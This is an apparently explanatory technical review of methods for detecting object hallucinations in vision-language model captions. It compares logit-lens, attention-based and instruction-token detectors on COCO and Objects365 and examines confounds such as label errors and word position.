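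*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) goes further and calls the original COCO annotations unsuitable for reliable hallucination evaluation. Two of the flaws it cites, incomplete outlines and inaccurate bounding boxes, don't matter for CHAIR, which only checks whether a category is present. Objects missing from the annotations are a problem for CHAIR too.

### How label errors change measured accuracy

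If label errors are unrelated to the score, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of objects labelled hallucinated that are actually real, and b the share of objects labelled real that are actually hallucinated. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

For example, with a true AUROC of 0.85, a = 10% and b = 5%, the measured value is 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.85, or about 0.80. Such errors make every detector look worse than it is and shrink the differences between detectors, so they could not have created the original gap between internal confidence and the baseline.

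Many of CHAIR's errors are related to the internal confidence score, though, and they can raise or lower the measured accuracy. The likely scores below are inferences from how internal confidence works.

| Case | CHAIR label | Likely internal confidence | Effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An orange car", with no fruit in the image | Hallucinated | High, if patches decode to the colour word | Too low |
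| "A great place for people", in an empty park | Hallucinated | Low | Too high |
| Two people described, one present | Real | High | Too high, because the invented person never counts as a miss |
| A background person that annotators missed | Hallucinated | High, if the model recognised the person | Too low |
| Parsley that annotators labelled as broccoli | Real | High, if the model made the same mistake | Too high |

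It is hard to say which effect is larger overall. Chen and colleagues checked part of the problem by giving each caption and its list of object words to Claude Sonnet 4.6, another language model, which removed words that did not refer to objects in the image. This removed 10 to 15% of the objects for Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but the detectors' relative performance stayed similar. But Claude received only the text, so it could not find objects that the annotators had missed or mislabelled.

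Evidence on the effect of annotation errors is mixed and comes from other kinds of comparison. *CONCOR* (2026) deleted COCO labels for 200 images, in one version deleting small objects more often because annotators are more likely to miss them. This did not change its ranking of methods meant to reduce hallucinations during text generation. In Neuhaus and Hein's study, however, correcting the labels changed the ranking of models considerably. InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on the original labels but came tenth of 17 on the corrected ones. The top models were within about one percentage point of each other on the original labels, so differences of that size between detectors on COCO should also be treated as weak evidence that one is better.

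## Detectors that change what is read or where

Internal confidence measures the probability of an object's word at every image token and every layer. A real object can get a low score because related words take some of the probability, and an absent object can get a high score because of one misleading reading among 18,432. Since late 2024, several groups have built detectors that change what is measured, where it is measured, or both.

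Most of these groups compared their detector with internal confidence on captions they generated themselves. Differences between detectors within one paper are informative, but AUROCs from different papers aren't directly comparable.

### ContextualLens

The logit lens compares each patch with the unembedding matrix's row for "car", which is the same whether the caption mentions a red car, a toy car or a car behind a bus. ContextualLens, introduced in *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025), instead compares each patch with the hidden state of the generated word, which depends on everything before it.

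It compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The original version averages the hidden states of all the words in an answer and takes the highest similarity with any image token. Park and Li adapted it to single objects:

s_CL(o) = max over i of cos(h_l'(o), h_l(k_i))

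Here h_l'(o) is the hidden state at the object's word in the caption after layer l', and h_l(k_i) is the hidden state of image token i after layer l.

The method doesn't need a patch to decode into a particular word, so it could also work for words that patches rarely decode to, such as verbs. Phukan and colleagues report that it detects hallucinations better than the logit lens for actions and for text in images, and does well on spatial relations and comparisons of attributes. They also use the similarities to draw boxes around the part of the picture that supports an answer.

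In LLaVA, the caption cannot affect internal confidence, but it does affect the hidden state of a caption word. A detector that reads this state can therefore give two mentions of a dog different scores, which might help detect an invented second dog. The drawback is that the words "a plate of broccoli" can also influence the score of "fork".

Other groups' tests don't show a clear advantage for ContextualLens. Park and Li had GPT-4o label wrong attributes and relations in captions of 500 COCO images, such as "a red car" for a blue one, and averaged each detector's scores over the words in the phrase. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ContextualLens had an AUROC of 0.740 on attributes and 0.665 on relations, against 0.742 and 0.694 for internal confidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ContextualLens was ahead by 0.02 on attributes and 0.03 on relations. Internal confidence may do better here than expected because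 "red" gets a low score if nothing in the picture is red.

*Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared internal confidence with ContextualLens on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Across five models, internal confidence scored between 0.42 and 0.56, and ContextualLens between 0.48 and 0.66. Many CLEVR answers are numbers, "yes" or "no", so it isn't surprising that reading image patches for the answer works badly.

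### GLSim

Park and Li object that internal confidence relies on a single patch and can be overconfident about absent objects. Their detector, GLSim, uses the logit lens only to choose patches. It works in four steps:

1. At one layer, find the K image tokens where the object's word has the highest logit-lens probability.
2. Take the cosine similarity between each of these tokens and the hidden state of the word in the caption, and average the results. This is the local score.
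3. Take the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and the hidden state of the last prompt token. This is the global score.
4. Combine the two scores with a weight w.

In symbols, with I(o) for the chosen tokens and t for the last prompt token:

s_local(o) = (1/K) · sum over i in I(o) of cos(h_l(k_i), h_l'(o))

s_global(o) = cos(h_l(t), h_l'(o))

s_GLSim(o) = w · s_global(o) + (1 − w) · s_local(o)

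For LLaVA-1.5-7B, K is 32, w is 0.6, and the layers l and l' are 32 and 31. Only the ranking of the patches matters in the first step. If a car's patches decode mainly to "vehicle", they may still be the patches where "car" is most probable, so the low probability of "car" harms this method less than it harms internal confidence.

The last prompt token comes after the whole image, so its hidden state can summarise the scene. The global score therefore measures roughly whether an object fits the scene, while the local score measures whether some region resembles the object. Park and Li give an example of each score failing. A caption of a birthday party mentioned a dining table that was not there, and the global score was high because tables suit parties. A caption of a motorcycle mentioned a handbag, and the local score was unreliable, probably because the leather seat looked like a handbag.

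GLSim was tested on 5,000 images from COCO and 5,000 from Objects365, which has 365 object categories and more labelled objects per image than COCO. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Images | Internal confidence | ContextualLens | GLSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.837 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | COCO | 0.710 | 0.787 | 0.848 |
| MiniGPT-4 | COCO | 0.757 | 0.849 | 0.870 |
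| Shikra | COCO | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.830 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Objects365 | 0.687 | 0.632 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Objects365 | 0.655 | 0.621 | 0.704 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Objects365 | 0.685 | 0.702 | 0.748 |
| Shikra | Objects365 | 0.644 | 0.596 | 0.697 |

GLSim beats internal confidence by 0.11 to 0.14 on COCO but only by 0.04 to 0.06 on Objects365. Internal confidence beats ContextualLens on three of the four models on Objects365. Part of the drop in GLSim's lead could come from the labels. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, 41% of the named objects counted as hallucinated on Objects365, compared with 22% on COCO, and some of the extra ones may be real objects that annotators filed under another category.

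GLSim also outperforms internal confidence on COCO with newer models. Its AUROC was 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.603 for internal confidence, and 0.732 for InternVL3-8B, compared with 0.633.

Park and Li also tested the parts of GLSim separately. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the local score with only one patch reached 0.765, compared with 0.729 for internal confidence. Averaging over 32 patches raised it to 0.788, and adding the global score raised it to 0.837. The global score alone, which compares no individual patch with the word, reached 0.793. So a good part of GLSim's accuracy on COCO comes from how well the object fits the whole scene, and this may help less with hallucinations that fit the scene well.

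Even with an AUROC of 0.837, GLSim's threshold is difficult to choose. Park and Li report results at the threshold with the highest F1 score for real objects. At that threshold, 81.8% of GLSim's decisions for LLaVA-1.5-7B were correct, but accepting every object would have been correct about 78% of the time. GLSim accepted 96.6% of real objects, and about 72% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. These figures imply that it caught only about 30% of the hallucinations at a threshold where most of its flags were correct.

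GLSim needs no training, but Park and Li chose its layers, K and w for each model on a separate validation set. Internal confidence has no such settings. GLSim's dependence on these settings may be one reason it did less well when Lai and colleagues ran it on other models. On COCO, it was better than internal confidence for four of five models, but on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 it scored 0.680 against 0.719. On Objects365, it was worse than internal confidence for InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl3.

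### SVAR

The Summed Visual Attention Ratio, or SVAR, doesn't use the content of the image tokens at all. It measures how much attention the model gives them when it writes a word. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions it can draw on, which include the image, the question and the caption so far. Jiang, Chen and colleagues add up the weight on the image tokens, average over the heads, and sum over layers 5 to 18:

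SVAR(o) = sum over l = 5, …, 18 of (1/H) · sum over h = 1, …, H of VAR_(l,h)(o)

where H is the number of heads and VAR_(l,h)(o) is the total weight that head h in layer l puts on the image tokens.

These layers were chosen because the model draws on the image there when it generates words for real objects, although the image patches don't yet decode into words that match their content. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, SVAR, the share of attention on the image summed over the 14 layers, averaged 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or about 12% and 9% per layer.

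The difference is statistically very clear because the sample had 6,239 words, but the two groups overlap a lot. The test statistics imply that the averages are about 0.9 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74, the same value Jiang, Chen and colleagues measured. They report this as an 8.82% improvement over internal confidence on the same words.

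SVAR's advantage over internal confidence depends on the model and the images. On Shikra, SVAR only matched internal confidence, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues suspect this is because Shikra attends strongly to the image in nearly all layers. In Park and Li's test, SVAR beat internal confidence for all four models on COCO, by 0.02 to 0.08, but was worse for three of the four on Objects365.

SVAR is fast because it needs no decoding. Lai and colleagues measured 13 milliseconds per image on LLaVA, against 95 for GLSim. But Park and Li point out that attention may be biased towards the text already written, and that some image tokens attract a lot of attention whatever they show. A word late in the caption also has more text before it, so a low SVAR could partly reflect the word's position.

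### Whether real and hallucinated words differ in attention

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that hallucinations come from too little attention to the image. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and measured attention in layers 20 to 27, where object words attend to the image most. They found no systematic difference in attention to the image between real and hallucinated objects. The supplement reports the same for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B, with a different range of layers for each model.

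Wang and colleagues disagree with Jiang, Chen and colleagues largely about which layers to measure. Wang and colleagues count layers from 1 and Jiang, Chen and colleagues count from 0, so layers 20 to 27 in Wang and colleagues' paper are layers 19 to 26 in the other. That range begins just after the last layer in SVAR. Both findings could be correct if attention differs in the earlier layers but is equal in the later ones.

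A conflict remains, because Wang and colleagues also describe the attention curves of real and hallucinated words as highly similar across the whole network. However, they plot these curves on an axis from 0 to 1, where a difference between 0.12 and 0.09 is easy to miss. Their detection test suggests that attention in the earlier layers differs. When they ran SVAR on captions of 500 COCO images, 65% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. If attention in layers 5 to 18 were unrelated to hallucination, this figure would be close to the share of hallucinated objects in the sample. That share is under a quarter in LLaVA's captions and would be half in a balanced sample.

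Even when average attention is equal, its distribution over heads can differ. Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention of individual heads, and it still separated real from hallucinated words with an AUROC of 0.87 when it used only layers 19 to 26. They also show maps in which the heads all focus on the bus when the model names a real bus, but focus on several different objects when it hallucinates "people".

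*Dual-path* measures compare attention to the image with attention to the text. In *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, hallucinations were frequent when the text contributed much more than the image. The amount of attention seems to carry some information about hallucination, but the difference is too small to explain most hallucinations by itself.

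### The Logit-Lens Consistency Check

The content of the attended patches may be more informative than the amount of attention they receive. Wang and colleagues found that, for a real suitcase, the patches with the most attention decoded to "suit" or "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". For a hallucinated cell phone, the attention was on a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone.

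Their Logit-Lens Consistency Check turns this into a detector:

1. Find the object words in the caption. These are nouns that give more than 15% of their attention to the image, on average over layers 20 to 27.
2. For each one, take the three image tokens with the most attention in those layers.
3. Decode each token with the logit lens and keep its most probable word.
4. Accept the object if at least one of the three words is similar enough in meaning to its name, and otherwise flag it.

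This change fixes two problems with internal confidence. A misleading patch elsewhere in the picture has no effect unless the object word attends to it, and the detector can accept a real car even if its patches decode to "vehicle" rather than "car". The detector might still accept an invented second dog if the word for it attends to the real dog.

Wang and colleagues tested the check on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images, with hallucinated objects as the positive class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

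| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SVAR | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Logit-Lens Consistency Check | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The sample was probably close to balanced. If 22.5% of the objects had been hallucinated, as in LLaVA's usual captions, internal confidence would have had to wrongly flag only about 10% of real objects to reach these figures, far fewer than would be possible with its AUROC in other tests. In a balanced sample, it would have wrongly flagged about 34%, which is more plausible.

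This matters for reading the table because flagging every object in a balanced sample already gives an F1 of 0.67. Under the same assumption, the check catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags about 22% of real objects. At LLaVA's usual rate of hallucination, a user would find about 52% of the check's flags correct, compared with 37% for internal confidence.

The result may be somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen the number of patches on the test images. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* compares different numbers, and its row for three patches is identical to the main result. F1 was 0.75 with two patches and 0.76 with four, both well above the F1 of internal confidence. With one patch it was 0.70, because many real objects failed the check.

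The check also depends on the logit lens producing meaningful words in the network's middle layers. F1 fell to 0.76 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 0.72 for Shikra and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL, the lens produced meaningful words only in the last one or two layers, so most of the layers in the check were of little use.

### Ambiguous regions and contextual expectation

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the attended patches cause the hallucination. They covered the patches with the most attention, had the model describe the picture again, and checked whether the hallucinated object was still in the caption. This splits hallucinations into two types:

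- In **visual uncertainty**, the object disappears. The model apparently mistook something unclear for the object. A hallucinated handbag, for example, went with attention to folds of clothing and small shadows.
- In **contextual prior**, the object stays, and attention moves to other patches. The model seems to name the object because it suits the scene. For a hallucinated microwave in a kitchen, the attended region decoded to "vent", apparently the ventilation that was really there.

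Over 500 images described by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ratio was about two to one in favour of visual uncertainty. (Wang and colleagues propose a separate correction for each type.)

The two types should affect internal confidence differently. If a hallucinated object comes from expectation alone, no patch needs to look like it, so its score should be low. If the model misread a patch, the wrong word may well appear at that patch, and the score may be high. However, the patches behind visual uncertainty often decoded to a third word. The region behind the handbag decoded to "bottle", and the region behind a hallucinated bicycle decoded to "truck" or "motor". Internal confidence could still catch such cases if "handbag" and "bicycle" have low probabilities everywhere.

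The two-to-one ratio is probably too high, because covering any part of a picture can change the whole caption and so remove an object from it. In the bicycle example, the new caption also left out a parked car that the first one had mentioned. Covering the same number of random patches would show how often this happens. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, random replacements rarely removed a real object, but hallucinated objects are likely to be less stable.

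EAZY, a detector introduced in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), zeroes the image tokens that receive the most attention and generates the answer again. If an object disappears from the answer, EAZY classifies it as hallucinated. Zeroing about 1.5% of the image tokens, or roughly nine of LLaVA's 576, considerably reduced hallucination.

If Wang and colleagues' split is right, this method should miss hallucinations that come from contextual expectation, since those remain after the removal. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* reports a 15% improvement over earlier detectors, but when Lai and colleagues ran EAZY on LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.681, compared with 0.735 for internal confidence. EAZY also took 3.9 seconds per image, about twice as long as writing the caption.

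### The Instruction Lens Score

The detectors described so far use evidence from the image tokens or from the word in the caption. Lai and colleagues apply the logit lens to the positions in between, which hold the user's instruction, such as "Please describe the image in detail."

Instruction tokens might carry more useful information than image tokens for two reasons. First, the causal mask prevents a patch in the top row of the image from drawing on anything below it, whereas every instruction token comes after the whole image and can combine evidence from all the patches. If one patch looks like a bag but nothing around it fits, an instruction token could in principle take that into account. Second, the logit lens suits instruction tokens better than image tokens because instruction tokens are text.

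The instruction positions decode mostly to words about the instruction, such as "describe" and "detailed", but also to some words about the picture. For a photograph of a baseball game, Lai and colleagues found "Baseball" and "MLB".

They then computed the highest probability of each object's word over the instruction positions, as internal confidence does over the image positions. This raised the AUROC on COCO by at least 0.08 in all the models they compared except InstructBLIP, where it was 0.72 at the instruction positions and 0.80 at the image positions. InstructBLIP's Q-Former has already combined the image with the instruction before the language model receives either, so the instruction positions may add little.

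The full Instruction Lens Score combines several parts. The first is a calibration factor:

S_cal(o) = max over j of softmax(W_U · z_j / τ)_o

Here z_j is the hidden state of instruction token j at the second-to-last layer, and τ is a temperature, set to 10, which makes the probabilities more even so that a single confident reading doesn't dominate. In the earlier example with logits of 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "the", dividing them by 10 changes the probabilities from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29.

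Lai and colleagues multiply this factor by GLSim's local score, so an object needs support from both the patches and the instruction. They then add a consistency score, which takes the four instruction tokens where the object's word is most probable and averages their hidden states to get a vector z̄:

S_con(o) = (2 − ‖h_o − z̄‖ / ‖h_o‖) · p̄

where h_o is the hidden state of the object's word in the caption, the double bars give a vector's length, and p̄ is the word's average probability at the four tokens. The final score is 0.4 times the first part plus 0.6 times the second.

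Their main test used 5,000 COCO images per run and five models. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Internal confidence | GLSim | Instruction Lens Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.869 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 0.651 | 0.671 | 0.751 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.719 | 0.680 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.677 | 0.733 | 0.810 |

Simply multiplying internal confidence by the calibration factor achieves much of the gain, raising AUROC from 0.735 to 0.839 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.677 to 0.788 on Qwen3-VL-8B. Decoding the instruction positions took only 4.5 milliseconds on LLaVA, because there are far fewer of them than image tokens. As with the original score, the caption cannot affect the result, because it comes after the instruction.

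The user's question can affect the score, however. If a user asks "Where is the umbrella?", the instruction already contains the word, which might raise the score of an umbrella that isn't there. A result on POPE, where every question names an object, suggests that the full score can still detect hallucinations in such cases. The full score reached 0.839 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, while internal confidence was near chance at 0.544.

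Instruction positions could also represent objects that merely suit the scene, because they summarise the whole picture. GLSim's global score, which uses the last of these positions, failed to flag the dining table at the birthday party. The results on COCO suggest that the benefit outweighs this risk on average, but they don't show how well the score detects contextual hallucinations.

The wording of the instruction also makes some difference. On LLaVA, longer instructions that asked for the same thing raised the detection AUROC from 0.869 to 0.893, but they also raised the share of hallucinated objects from 22.3% to 25.5%. Instruction length hardly mattered on Qwen3-VL.

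Lai and colleagues also tested the detectors on LLaVA-RLAIF-V, a version of LLaVA trained further to hallucinate less. Only 6.7% of the objects it named were hallucinated. All three detectors did worse on it than on the original model, with AUROCs of 0.678 for internal confidence, 0.724 for GLSim and 0.801 for the Instruction Lens Score. Lai and colleagues suggest that the remaining hallucinations are harder to detect because the further training removed the easy ones.

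### Detectors that learn from examples

None of these scores involves training, although several have settings to choose for each model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues instead used labelled captions to train a two-layer network on the image attention of every head in layers 5 to 18. They trained it on 80% of their 6,239 labelled words and tested it on the rest, where it had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for SVAR on the full set. The gain comes from weighting heads separately instead of averaging them, but it requires several thousand labels, and a network trained on COCO captions may learn patterns that don't carry over to other pictures or prompts. HalLoc, which Lai and colleagues describe, trains a separate detector on a purpose-built dataset of hallucinated answers, which takes considerable extra computation.

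## Tests for reliance on word position and on the image

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so a detector could do well on standard tests just by tracking each word's position. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Princeton tested how much this explains the accuracy of internal confidence and competing detectors. They ran seven detectors on six open models, then altered the captions, images and prompts to see which detectors still worked.

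Five of the detectors use the model's internal states: internal confidence, ContextualLens, GLSim, SVAR and the Prelim Attention Score (PAS). PAS adds up the attention from a word to the caption before it and treats a high total as a sign of hallucination. The other two detectors use only the output probabilities. One uses the probability of the word itself, and the other uses the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

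In the main test, each model described 5,000 COCO validation images in detail. Hallucinated objects were the positive class, and only the first mention of each object counted.

### The token position baseline

The token position baseline scores each object by the position of its first token, counted from the start of the caption. It uses neither the image nor the caption's meaning. If "dog" starts at token 12 and "frisbee" at token 85, the baseline ranks the frisbee as more likely to be hallucinated.

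| Model | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, token position | Average precision, internal confidence | Average precision, token position | Average precision at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.786 | 0.834 | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.251 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.748 | 0.832 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.228 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.382 | 0.372 | 0.208 |
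| InternVL2-8B | 0.771 | 0.770 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.698 | 0.722 | 0.256 | 0.272 | 0.151 |
| Mean | 0.762 | 0.797 | 0.481 | 0.455 | 0.214 |

Internal confidence had a higher AUROC than token position only on InternVL2, by 0.001. Dividing token position by caption length raised that baseline's mean AUROC to 0.805. The best detectors, SVAR and PAS, scored only slightly higher, at 0.813 and 0.812.

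Internal confidence looks better on average precision, where it beat token position on four of the six models. Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking, which here means the objects that a detector would flag first. Internal confidence therefore seems at least as good as raw position at picking out the most suspicious objects, but worse at ordering the rest. (Position divided by caption length was slightly ahead on this metric too, with a mean of 0.490.)

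Position may work so well for several reasons. Chen and colleagues suggest that models infer further objects from those they have already named, and that they usually mention large, obvious objects first and harder-to-recognise ones later. The image may also matter less as the caption goes on. *NoLan* (2026) compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without the image and found that they tended to become more similar at later positions. However, the trend was uneven, and the comparison covered all words, not just objects.

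### Different results for the same model

Internal confidence had a higher AUROC here than in the original test by Jiang and colleagues, at 0.786 compared with 0.68 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.881 compared with 0.83 for InstructBLIP. The original test used different images and took the highest probability among a word's tokens instead of the first token's.

These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Park and Li also used 5,000 COCO validation images, the first token and the first mention. Like Chen and colleagues, they had the model always choose the most probable next token. They got AUROCs of 0.729 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.819 for InstructBLIP. With about 19,000 objects in the LLaVA sample, the random choice of images should change the AUROC by only about 0.01, so most of the remaining 0.06 difference probably comes from details of the code, such as how it matches object names to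 tokens.

Other detectors' scores changed by different amounts. On InstructBLIP, the AUROC of output probability rose from 0.651 in Park and Li's test to 0.811 in the later one. GLSim's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B barely changed, from 0.837 to 0.835, but its lead over internal confidence shrank from 0.108 to 0.049. On InstructBLIP the order reversed, with internal confidence at 0.881 and GLSim at 0.863. A lead of a few hundredths in one paper is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

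### How position can distort attention scores

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) had already found that position can mislead detectors based on attention. They measured attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same layers SVAR uses, but counted only the 20 patches with the most attention. On average, real objects had more attention than hallucinated ones. But when they compared words at the same position in the caption, hallucinated objects usually had at least as much attention as real ones.

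This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group. It can happen here because attention to the image falls as the caption goes on, and real objects tend to come earlier. Some invented numbers show how:

| | Attention, early words | Attention, late words | Share of words that are early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
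| Real objects | 0.14 | 0.08 | 80% | 0.128 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.15 | 0.09 | 20% | 0.102 |

Hallucinated objects have more attention in both columns, but their average is lower because most of them come late.

Repeated mentions have a similar effect. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and they repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. This may help explain why Jiang, Chen and colleagues found a clear difference and Wang and colleagues did not. Much of the difference that SVAR relies on could come from position.

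A detector's scores can correlate with token position even if the detector doesn't rely on it. Internal confidence, for example, could be lower for objects mentioned late because more of them are absent from the image. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of the other four internal detectors had rank correlations of at least 0.70 with token position, while Chen and colleagues describe the correlation for internal confidence as weak. They had to vary word position to test which detectors depend on it.

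### Deleting or replacing earlier sentences

Chen and colleagues took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the complete sentences before each object, and recomputed its scores. This moves the word earlier but leaves the image unchanged, so a detector that relies on the image should give about the same score, while one that relies on position should rate the object as less likely to be hallucinated.

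Deleting the sentences also removes their content, which could affect the score. So in a second version, the researchers replaced each sentence with a neutral one of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the content but keeps the object at roughly the same position. If deletion lowers a score by 1 and replacement lowers it by 0.3, about 70% of the drop is due to the change in position.

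On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 20% of the drop for ContextualLens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. The high percentages for SVAR and PAS make sense because more attention tends to go to the image when there is less caption text before a word.

The two output-based detectors moved in the opposite direction or hardly changed. Without the earlier text to suggest a word such as "spoon", the model may give it a lower probability, which makes it look more like a hallucination.

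Internal confidence doesn't depend on the caption, so neither change affects it. This rules out a dependence on word position but doesn't show that the score detects hallucinations well, since a detector that assigned a fixed random number to each word in each picture would also pass.

The other internal detectors depended less directly on word position in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4. Of the four, SVAR and PAS depended on it most consistently across models.

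### Asking for the smallest objects first

Word position helps detect hallucinations only if models name the most obvious objects first, and a user can easily change that order. Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious parts of the image before the prominent objects. A blind person might ask for a similar description to learn about things that are easy to miss.

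With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its captions. To isolate the effect of the new order, the researchers compared detection accuracy on the objects the model named under both prompts. A detector that uses the image should do about equally well with either prompt, since the objects and the picture are the same.

Token position did no better than the output probabilities, and SVAR and PAS fell close to chance. Internal confidence, ContextualLens and GLSim all did better. SVAR and PAS also lost a lot of accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but less on the three newer models.

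In LLaVA, unlike in InstructBLIP, a word's internal confidence is the same under both prompts, so the accuracy of this confidence on the shared objects should barely change. Accuracy over the whole caption could still fall if the prompt leads the model to name more small objects, which are harder to read from the patches.

The baseline improved when Chen and colleagues used the opposite prompt, which asked for the most obvious objects first. Token position divided by caption length then reached a mean AUROC of 0.818, higher than any of the seven detectors, compared with 0.755 for internal confidence. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, changing the prompt alone took position from the best detector to one no better than output probability.

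### Replacing the image with a blank one

Chen and colleagues also replaced every image with a plain grey one, keeping the original captions and labels. A grey image can't help distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones, so a detector that relies on the image should fall to chance, which is an average precision of 0.228 on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

Internal confidence fell to chance or below, as did the two output-based detectors. ContextualLens and GLSim ended up just above chance. SVAR and PAS kept nearly all their accuracy on both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so they seem to get most of their accuracy on these models without using the image's content. They were more sensitive to the image in some of the newer models, with SVAR losing accuracy on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, and PAS on InternVL2.

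When LLaVA processes the same grey image every time, the hidden states at the image positions don't change, so internal confidence gives each word a single score across all 5,000 captions. "Chair" scores the same whether or not the original picture had a chair. Scores can then differ between real and hallucinated objects only because some words are hallucinated more often than others, and the detector can fall below chance if the frequently hallucinated words happen to score higher on a grey image.

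This test shows that the score depends on the image, but not that it uses the image correctly. Park and Li give an example in which internal confidence is high for an absent object because of patches in the wrong part of the picture. Errors like this also depend on the image, so a detector could make many of them and still pass the test by falling to chance on a blank image. Output probability also passed, although it had the lowest mean AUROC of the seven detectors, at 0.703.

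### Hallucinations that persist without the image

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort hallucinations by their likely cause. They gave the model the original caption with a grey image and checked which token it predicted at the position of the hallucinated object. If it still predicted the same object, they classified the hallucination as language-based, since the text alone was enough to produce it. They classified the rest as image-sensitive. Many of these probably occur because the model misread something in the picture.

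A detector that uses the image should do better on language-based hallucinations than on image-sensitive ones, where the hidden states may contain the same mistake as the caption.

The results fit this expectation. On language-based hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, all five internal detectors had an average precision 0.12 to 0.24 higher than the output-based ones. On image-sensitive hallucinations, output-based detection matched the best internal detector and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, it beat all five, including internal confidence.

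However, the way the hallucinations were split probably exaggerates the advantage on language-based ones. This group consists of words the model would predict from the caption alone, so the model was probably also confident when it first wrote them, which makes them especially hard to catch from output probabilities. Even token position beat the output-based detectors on this group.

The image-sensitive group is also less clearly defined. A grey image is an unusual input and may change the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the original picture, so some language-based hallucinations could end up in this group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and base their main claim on the language-based group.

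The results suggest that internal confidence helps most in detecting objects that the model added because they fit the text, such as a fork next to a plate of broccoli. When the model has misread the picture, the output probability may work just as well, and it takes almost no extra computation.

### Objects365 and newer models

Chen and colleagues repeated the main test on 5,000 images from Objects365. Token position lost more accuracy than internal confidence:

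| Model | Internal confidence | Token position | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.670 | 0.729 | 0.698 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.642 | 0.721 | 0.690 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.729 | 0.758 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.688 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.693 | 0.623 | 0.577 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.590 | 0.562 | 0.578 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.639 |

The results for Qwen3-VL are the clearest reason to prefer internal confidence despite its lower average on COCO. On Objects365, the model's hallucinations did not reliably come later than its real objects, and the AUROC of token position fell from 0.739 to 0.568. The AUROC of internal confidence barely changed, at 0.688 compared with 0.691. If captions might not follow the usual order, a somewhat less accurate detector that doesn't depend on that order could be the better choice.

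In the same table, internal confidence was less accurate on both LLaVA models than output probability, the baseline it was meant to improve on. The two were about equal on InstructBLIP. Park and Li had found the opposite for LLaVA-1.5-7B on Objects365, with 0.687 for internal confidence and 0.629 for output probability, so this comparison also seems to depend on the implementation.

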